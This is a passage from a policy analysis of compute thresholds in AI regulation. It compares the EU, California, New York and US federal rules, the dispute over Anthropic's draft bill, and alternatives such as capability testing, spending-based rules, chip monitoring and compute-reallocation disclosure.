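Using 10,000 times more run-time compute turns a 1,000-token answer into one of 10 million tokens, which costs $100 at GPT-6 Sol's output price. Training a model with 10^27 operations would cost about $2.3 billion at the reserved chip price used earlier, as much as the extra run-time compute for 23 million questions. The extra run-time compute would therefore be cheaper than training the larger model for someone with a handful of important questions, but not for a company with billions of requests.

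Ord and Ruiloba Portilla roughly agree on how much run-time compute it takes to replace training compute. Ruiloba Portilla's rate is 25 times the tokens for each tenfold cut in training, so a thousandfold cut would take about 16,000 times the tokens, close to Ord's 10,000. They disagree on whether the rate holds for a cut that large. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote the analysis on a fellowship at MIRI, thinks the flattening curves limit what any given amount of training can achieve. Villalobos and Atkinson also found thousandfold reductions only where answers were easy to check. On present evidence, Ord's example is plausible for code and formal proofs but not for most other work.

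Ord accepts that returns flatten but points out that companies keep finding ways to use larger budgets. His revised report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), is also milder. It says that run-time scaling "complicates" the use of training thresholds but that regulators needn't abandon them, because models with a lot of training also benefit from extra run-time compute and are still likely to be the most capable. The Erdős results fit this argument, since four models got nothing from a budget that let Astra solve two conjectures.

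The reply is more convincing about the leaders staying above the threshold than about everything below it being safe, because an attacker only needs a model that can complete one harmful task at an affordable price.

Ord also describes how run-time compute could improve the model itself. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, searched through possible moves and then learned to choose the same moves without searching. Repeating this many times made it far stronger than human champions. Developers might do the same with language models by training them on answers that took a lot of reasoning to produce. Ord thought it unclear whether this would work, and Ruiloba Portilla found suitable conditions for it but no direct evidence that companies were doing it. Since this computation happens during development, a law could count it as training compute.

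A threshold that covers the compute people use at run time would be much harder to write. Ord objects that current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a run-time threshold would have to regulate how people use them. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Cloud companies would also struggle to identify dangerous customers. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a training customer is usually large and identifiable, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software.

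Ansari's survey, published in September 2026, finds that none of the threshold regimes it covers imposes a duty related to inference. It covers only the EU's AI Act, a US executive order no longer in force, and a non-statutory British code, and leaves out California's law. However, Ord reports that the AI Act's code of practice requires developers of the most advanced models to account for run-time compute. Training compute still determines which developers the threshold covers, so a model trained with 10^24 operations stays below it even if a user uses 10,000 times the usual compute on a question.

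## How compute thresholds are written and which models they catch

Most laws and bills that use training compute set their main threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. They differ more in which computation they count, what they require of developers above the threshold, and who can change it.

### The rules so far

President Biden set the first of these thresholds in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. A company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government, report how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but several American states and members of Congress have since adopted the same threshold.

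| Rule | Date | Compute threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 10^25 for "systemic risk"; 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26, with more duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
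| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | 10^26 | Bill in the US Senate |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 10^26, with duties that depend on revenue | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | 10^26, with tiers by revenue and spending | Bill in the US House |

Illinois SB 315 also sets its threshold at 10^26. The US Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has the harshest consequences for exceeding the threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers could not release a model above it without joining a government testing programme, and would have to hand over code, training data and parameters on request.

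European rules set two compute thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider has fairly light duties, such as documenting how the model was made. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

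A provider can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is an exception and doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of other features, such as its number of users. In Europe, the threshold therefore mostly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make its case first.

### Compute as a first filter

A regulator can't examine every new model closely, so it needs a simple way to choose which ones to examine. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available for this, mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Test scores require a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it.

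Evasion is also less of a problem for compute thresholds than for most legal limits. For a given training method, a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold usually gets a weaker, and so less dangerous, model. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so the duties fall mainly on developers with the money to meet them.

Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to give regulators an early view of possible risks and to make companies invest in understanding them. Closer tests can then determine which safety measures a model needs, because Heim and Koessler don't think compute alone should decide that. A law might impose some measures as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

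Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them are dangerous, and testing one model thoroughly costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. If a compute threshold catches 50 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, testing costs $50 million. The regulator then tests 42 harmless models and doesn't test two dangerous ones.

The best-known criticism of this approach is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold soon becomes obsolete. Small models keep beating much larger ones from a year or so earlier. Hooker's examples include Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B even though, by the usual approximation, it took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24.

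Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper raises relevant challenges but misjudges what thresholds are for. Their reply answers the complaint that compute measures danger badly, because a filter can tolerate the 42 false alarms in the example. It deals less well with the two misses, because a model below the threshold never gets the closer test that would have corrected the mistake. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and would leave part of that problem to other laws.

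### What counts towards the total

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They see no empirical basis for adding other compute, because scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute. They also note that many companies may fine-tune the same model, and each would have to measure its compute again. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, though it took about 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

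A recital in the EU AI Act counts all the computation that goes into making a model more capable before its release, which includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data as well as pre-training. California's law counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Biden's order covered pre-training and post-training but left out synthetic data, according to an article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter.

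The choice between these counts mattered little when pre-training made up nearly all of the total, but reasoning training has changed that. In this stage, a model practises solving problems at length, usually through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, it catches up in about five months. Growth that fast can't continue for long afterwards, because it would soon require more chips than the developer has.

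Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and the same amount for reasoning training. The European count includes both, which puts the model well above the threshold at 1.8 × 10^25, while a count of pre-training alone would put it just below. Heim and Koessler's argument that fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer holds for models like this.

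Their practical objection about downstream companies is still valid, and the Commission has a rule that addresses it. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $29 million at the reserved chip price used earlier. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original took, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

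This rule spares small businesses that adapt a model for their own use, as in the $11 fine-tuning job described earlier. But modifications that use well under a third of the original training compute can add a great deal of capability. In one of Epoch AI's examples, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent. If another company had done the same to DeepSeek's base model, the European rule would not have made that company the provider of a new model.

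### What a single total leaves out

A compute total counts every operation equally, but some operations add far more capability than others, as R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 both illustrate. Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, its probable base model. With that training and longer reasoning at run time, the score on a test of difficult science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Epoch AI expects that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

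Epoch AI also describes as problems that developers use compute in ways many rules don't count, and that what a model can do in use depends on more than its training.

Much of the uncounted computation takes place in other models. A student model benefits from its teacher's training, but the usual methods don't count that training. Reinforcement learning may also need a reward model to score the answers of the model being trained, and a laboratory might generate and process millions of answers to build one. Moonshot used models to create practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. This sort of work shapes what a model learns but doesn't fit neatly into the existing categories.

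The AI Act counts synthetic data, but this only partly solves the problem. In the earlier distillation example, counting the teacher's text raises the student's total only from 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^23 operations, about a ninetieth of the European systemic-risk threshold. The total still excludes the 10^26 operations that made the teacher worth copying.

Smaller omissions rarely affect whether a model exceeds a threshold, because thresholds are so far apart. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. Adding a quarter to a model's compute total pushes it over a threshold only if it was already within 20 per cent below it. Leaving out the teacher model's training run, or treating R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as ordinary pre-training, is a much larger mistake.

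Even a better count of training operations would leave out what a model gains from tools. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better on tests when it could use them, with no change in its training. Anthropic's Claude Code gives an existing model access to files and programs, which lets the model do much more programming work than it could on its own.

Epoch AI still sees some value in compute thresholds. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use in advance, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the most advanced abilities will probably keep appearing first in the most expensive models. But if training methods keep changing, updating the threshold won't be enough. Regulators would also need to know how much capability each kind of computation adds, which researchers understand poorly.

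### Models above and below the lines

The number of models trained with more than 10^25 operations has grown quickly. Epoch AI had identified over 30 by June 2025, a little over two years after OpenAI released GPT-4. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will be above this threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90 per cent intervals). It also forecasts that the number of new models crossing each threshold will rise every year.

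For the EU, this would mean three to ten times as many models as in mid-2025. Regulators' work might not grow as much, because one company can take similar precautions for several models. Even 306 models would be few compared with the number developers publish. But an office that can examine 20 new models a year in depth would need another way to choose which ones to examine.

More compute doesn't always mean a better model, even at the same company. GPT-5 followed GPT-4.5 in 2025 and is more capable. By the rough estimates used earlier, both models are above the European threshold, but only GPT-4.5 is above California's.

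OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 before California's law came into force, but the two models illustrate how the law would work. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a company that had trained GPT-4.5 would have to publish one whatever it trained next. The law also requires a report with each new frontier model. The company would have to provide one for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model.

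Specialised models can be dangerous with much less compute. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a fifth of the European threshold and a forty-fifth of California's. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, partly to make the model harder to misuse. A less careful developer could include them without using more compute.

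Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, so it would have covered Evo 2. A lower threshold for one subject makes sense if an ability depends heavily on the type of training data. Later rules mostly dropped the separate threshold. The European duties cover general-purpose models, so they might not apply to a DNA model of any size.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

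A fixed threshold becomes inaccurate in two ways as AI develops. Training budgets grow, so more developers train models above the threshold, including many that are ordinary for their time, which is an argument for raising it. Training methods also improve, so a dangerous ability that once required more compute than the threshold can later be reached with less, and this is a reason to lower it.

Four of the models compared earlier show why no single compute threshold fixes both errors. The table lists them from lowest to highest score on Epoch AI's general capability index.

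| Threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-235B | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| 10^25 | Above | Below | Below | Above |
| 10^26 | Below | Below | Below | Below |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the weakest of the four but took several times as much compute as either open-weight model. Any compute threshold low enough to catch Kimi K2.5 therefore also catches the weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The differences in score are small and uncertain, but the same problem arises whenever a newer model outperforms an older one that took more compute.

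The two arguments aren't equally strong for every kind of danger. Because methods have improved, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If the older model was worth examining for a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a toxin, the new one is too, even if it looks ordinary beside the leading models. When a danger requires a fixed level of capability, growing budgets alone don't create false alarms, so raising the threshold needs another justification.

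Heim and Koessler suggest reasons to raise a compute threshold. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size pose little risk, or society may become better at dealing with attacks and failures. Cheaper training also brings poorer developers into scope, which makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive. The added burden and expense are real, but they don't show whether the additional models are safe.

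Laws and bills give different bodies the job of keeping compute thresholds current. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definition each year. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that even a regulator with the power to update such criteria may find it difficult.

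The summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions only a power to increase its thresholds. A regulator could use this power to relieve small developers as budgets grow, but not to respond when a dangerous ability comes to need much less compute. Raising a threshold would make such an ability fall below it sooner. Suppose an ability needs ten times the threshold today and the compute it needs falls threefold a year. By the overtaking formula used earlier, it falls below a fixed threshold after 2.1 years. If the regulator also triples the threshold every year, this takes just over one year.

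### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that safety specialists found the draft too lax, while the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it would cover too many companies.

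The safety specialists were mostly concerned with a threshold based on harm rather than compute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Critics thought this made a dangerous model too hard to stop. They also objected that the draft set no standards for outside evaluators.

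Sacks's objection was about compute. In an October 17 post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

David Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. He also argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

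The 10^27 figure is his own, but it isn't implausible. If training runs had grown about fourfold a year from GPT-4.5's estimated training compute in early 2025, they would have passed 10^27 by late 2026, although GPT-5 shows that training runs don't always grow.

The argument about cost has the same form as the tractor problem. Compliance is an indivisible input to the extent that a safety plan or an outside review costs a small developer as much as a large one. If compliance costs every company $3 million a year, then at the reserved chip price used earlier, that is 13 per cent of the cost of a training run at 10^25 operations and 0.13 per cent of the cost of one at 10^27.

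This comparison exaggerates the burden, though, because a developer spends money on much more than its final run. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs took 10 to 23 per cent of spending on compute for research and development. A company that can afford a $23 million final run therefore probably spends $100 million to $240 million on such compute in total, and $3 million is only 1 to 3 per cent of that. Such a company may still call itself a startup, but few companies in Silicon Valley have this much to spend on training their own models.

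Sacks's word "eventually" therefore matters. Heim and Koessler cite a long-term rate at which the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. Many more companies could then afford one, and a fixed compliance cost would be a much heavier burden for them. Recently, however, chip rental prices have risen, which makes training runs more expensive.

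Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommends duties only for large developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. A developer counts as large if it has annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. An essay from the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes the same test. A small company that crossed the compute threshold would have no new duties until it also met one of the financial thresholds.

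The draft bill's reach depends on whether it kept this second condition. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals. Baker Botts also describes the size test, but attributes it to the framework rather than to the bill. If the bill has only the 10^25 compute threshold, Sacks's warning about most of Silicon Valley could come true as training gets cheaper. The size test would prevent that for as long as those companies stayed below its revenue and spending limits.

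Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave the company's main public response to the controversy. He described the draft as the framework put into legislative language and replied to four main criticisms, about state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that would justify blocking one, and the incidents of the previous summer. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the reply at length and finds its concessions inadequate. Cimino promised to reconsider the "risk thresholds", meaning the harm figures of $1 billion and 50 people, not the compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

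Sacks had made a similar charge in October 2025, during the debate about SB 53, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could benefit everyone, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. Amodei added that SB 53 was designed to affect only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. That answer depends entirely on the revenue test, since a compute threshold alone applies regardless of a developer's revenue.

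A size test solves the problem of fixed costs by letting smaller companies build the same models without the same duties. Any company that can spend $1 billion a year on research can easily afford a $23 million training run, so under Anthropic's proposal the size test mostly determines who is covered. The developers it exempts could still build dangerous models. Z.ai, for example, spent $216 million on research and development compute in the period Denain and Wu studied, far below the limit, though its spending has probably grown since. The US government's testers later judged its GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking.

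Anthropic concedes in its framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. If it does fall, a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could be dangerous, and a developer of any size would have no duties for it. The opposite problem is that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier, which is why Sacks wants a higher threshold.

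## Other ways to draw the line

A fixed compute threshold depends on the four conditions listed at the start: dangerous capability takes a lot of compute, few can afford it, regulators can see who uses it, and the capability doesn't later become cheaper. The main alternatives rely on fewer of these conditions. Some still measure compute but move the threshold, while others are based on what a model can do, how much its developer spends, or where the chips are.

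### Thresholds that move

A law could raise its threshold on a fixed schedule, for example by doubling it every year. Developers would then know years ahead which models it would cover. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a slowly rising threshold because only a handful of the largest companies would have to comply. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also wants the threshold to rise so that it affects few models. But a schedule relies on a forecast of how training runs will grow, and they don't always grow as expected, as GPT-5's smaller final run showed.

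A relative threshold moves with the largest model. One option in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, is to cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one at the time. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover about 15 models a year, and that raising the threshold to about a third would cover about seven. The margins of error are wide, but both numbers stay roughly stable from year to year, while the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster and faster.

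A relative threshold therefore keeps the number of regulated developers small even as training gets cheaper, but dangerous abilities become available below it sooner. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^27 operations, and the model it produces is the first to show a dangerous ability. Suppose also that the size of the largest run grows by a factor of four each year, while the compute needed to reproduce the ability falls by a factor of three.

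| Years from now | Largest training run | Relative threshold (a tenth) | Compute needed for the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^25 |

The ability falls below the relative threshold after about 11 months, whereas it would have stayed above a threshold fixed at 10^26 for 2.1 years. By the third year, a developer can reproduce it for about $84 million at the reserved chip price used earlier, using less than a hundredth of the compute at the relative threshold. The regulator is still examining about 15 models a year, so it can't see the problem from its caseload.

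Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used. Many companies keep this secret, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and announce the threshold.

The frontier can also be defined by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Since the leading open-weight models trail by three to seven months, this definition would include them even when their training compute is below the European threshold. But it excludes a model that only matches the frontier of two years ago, even though that model's abilities are as dangerous as they were then.

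### Testing for dangerous abilities

A rule for a fixed danger can avoid this problem by testing for the dangerous ability itself. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed in June 2026, takes this approach to hacking. It tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

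A test like this works even if danger doesn't require much training compute, because a small model can fail it as easily as a large one. It could also catch distilled models. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's RAISE Act originally covered these explicitly, but amendments in March 2026 removed them. Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI, the government's testing centre, to write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

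The federal tests may not cover small models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt lower-cost AI. If so, the government will not test the models that matter most as training gets cheaper. Outsiders can't easily check, because the framework that agencies finalised by early August is confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, although OpenAI has said it submitted Astra.

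De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests borrowing a compromise from export control. For decades, the US government has published technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish a compute or capability screen so that developers can tell whether they face a review, and keep only the tests classified.

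Developers also set capability levels for themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which certain abilities trigger stronger security and limits on deployment. These frameworks don't constrain rivals that have none, and the developers can rewrite them. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, says in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that all three have walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years.

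Any test has a weakness in timing, because it can't be run until there is a model to examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. They add that developers have a reason not to look for bad results if finding one brings them under the law.

Tests can also miss abilities that appear only with a large run-time budget. Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 1 per cent of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, while an attacker who makes 300 has a 95 per cent chance.

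Transformer would keep compute as a first filter and restrict only the models that prove dangerous in tests. This removes the incentive to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, but models below the compute threshold would still be exempt. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation would close that gap by counting a model as a "frontier model" under the FRONTIER Act if it meets either a compute threshold or a benchmark threshold.

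Somebody still has to run the benchmark on models from small developers. Government testers can examine an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 after its release, but by then nobody can recall the downloaded copies. If AI became more scale-neutral, regulators would have many more models to test and would learn about many of them only after release.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as organisations. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They wrote in 2025 that five to ten American companies were building frontier systems.

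A spending test avoids many disputes about how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether work repeated after a failed training run should count twice, and whether a small model should be covered if its developer used a large one to find its design. Research spending also tends to change more slowly than training methods, so lawmakers wouldn't have to revise the trigger as often.

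The law would cover everything a large developer makes, including small models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding but probably took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It could also deal with dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a training method. Companies could report new abilities at regular intervals, so the law wouldn't need a rule for when an updated model becomes a new one.

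Drawing the line this way replaces the assumption that danger comes from large training runs with the assumption that it comes from large companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) questions the second assumption, citing DeepSeek as a small organisation that can build influential and potentially risky models. By the rough estimate given earlier, DeepSeek's development compute for V3 would cost a small fraction of $1 billion.

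The Californian report also warns that size tests may cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Tests based on total revenue have this problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid it by counting only spending on AI. The venture capital firm a16z still prefers revenue in *What counts as an AI startup*, because so many developers build on other people's models that total training cost is nearly impossible to measure. King points out that because the strictest tier of the FRONTIER Act requires both high revenue and high spending, a research company with no sales could spend well over $10 billion and escape it.

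A large developer might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have less to say about small developers. They accept that regulating large companies might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, although they think it would still be necessary. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

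### Watching and limiting chips

Governments could also monitor the hardware, which would restore the third condition, that regulators can see who is using the compute. They could require owners to register advanced chips, or have cloud companies check customers' identities and report very large jobs. Belfield suggests selling the newest chips only to companies that accept oversight.

Ansari rates 20 such measures by how soon they could work. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But that figure assumes cooperative customers. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a customer spreads a training run across providers.

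The size of cluster that triggers a report also matters. Biden's revoked order set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed, along with a minimum network speed. A developer could complete a run of 10^26 operations in nine months with about 11,000 H100s, far below that threshold.

A treaty between rivals would need measures that don't rely on the chip owner's cooperation. One proposal is to put a tamper-resistant meter on each chip to count the chip's operations. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years to deploy them widely. The H100 already has performance counters, but its designers intended them to help find faults, not to resist tampering.

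The most ambitious plan comes from MIRI, which wants an international agreement to stop dangerous AI development. States would ban training above 10^24 operations, move all but small clusters into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient and check each other's compliance. The proposed cap is a tenth of the European threshold and at least a hundred times smaller than the estimates for GPT-4.5. People could still run existing models. Governments wouldn't have to trust developers to take precautions with models above the cap, because nobody would be allowed to train them.

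### When small clusters are enough

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains how such an agreement could become unworkable. The agreement works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the cap stay harmless. Better algorithms weaken both conditions. So does distributed training, because a group could spread a large run over many small, unmonitored clusters.

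Barnett relies on estimates discussed earlier that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If this continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would probably be impossible.

Suppose monitoring exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. At the speed used earlier, one of them can do about 1.5 × 10^23 operations in nine months. A dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations today would have to become about 660 times cheaper to fit. The overtaking formula gives these times:

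| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a run fits on 16 chips |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 14 years |
| 3-fold | 5.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.6 years |

The first rate is Gundlach's low estimate. It may be the most relevant for a small cluster if the best new methods mainly help large runs, but it leaves out the faster progress on test scores. The range is too wide to predict when the window will close. Barnett also thinks there may be no clear warning before the point of no return, and so wants governments to act early.

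Restrictions on research are meant to slow this decline. One way to enforce them would be to track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks it would be harder to keep a programme secret because few people can advance the frontier, but that this advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Control becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its parameters may take up only about a terabyte, and no government can yet verify that a rival has deleted every copy. A treaty would then have to cover even the small clusters that could run the model. The example above therefore shows how long the controls might last if nobody trains such a model openly first.

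For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to use the cloud instead. Small developers could still rent computing by the hour, and the chips would stay where governments could find them.

Even an agreement that everyone obeys may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause development. Total compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frozen frontier sooner and leave its rival less time to respond. Both countries have a reason to cooperate only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from the agreement. In one of Gan's examples, this lasts until month 18.9, a figure that depends on the model's assumptions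 and is not a forecast. On Ansari's timetable, tamper-resistant controls would take at least five and a half years to become widespread, so they could arrive years too late if negotiators waited until a pause had begun to develop them.

### Disclosing how companies use their compute

Companies can also slow frontier AI development without a cap on individual training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies shift computing from research that makes models more capable to other work, such as serving customers. Each company would log all its chip-hours, sort the work into categories and publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures.

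In their example, a company that isn't slowing down puts 66 per cent of its compute into making models more capable. Under a slowdown, that share falls to 20 per cent, and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

Companies could cheat by mislabelling such research or by using chips they leave out of the accounts. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to evade them. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a reported share of 20 per cent could really be 26 per cent, still far below 66 per cent.

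Limiting the share of compute that a company uses for research doesn't limit the amount. Suppose a company cuts its research share from 66 to 20 per cent but triples its total compute every year. After about 13 months, it uses as much compute for research as it did before the cut. The agreed share would have to keep falling to hold research compute steady.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour a similar shift, but only after automated AI research crosses a threshold that signals severe risk. They aren't certain that the shift's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

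A plan of this kind slows the companies that would develop dangerous new abilities first, which delays both those abilities and cheap copies of them. It does little about abilities that have already spread, and slowing the largest companies would have little effect if small developers could advance the frontier themselves.

### Defences that work whatever the developer's size

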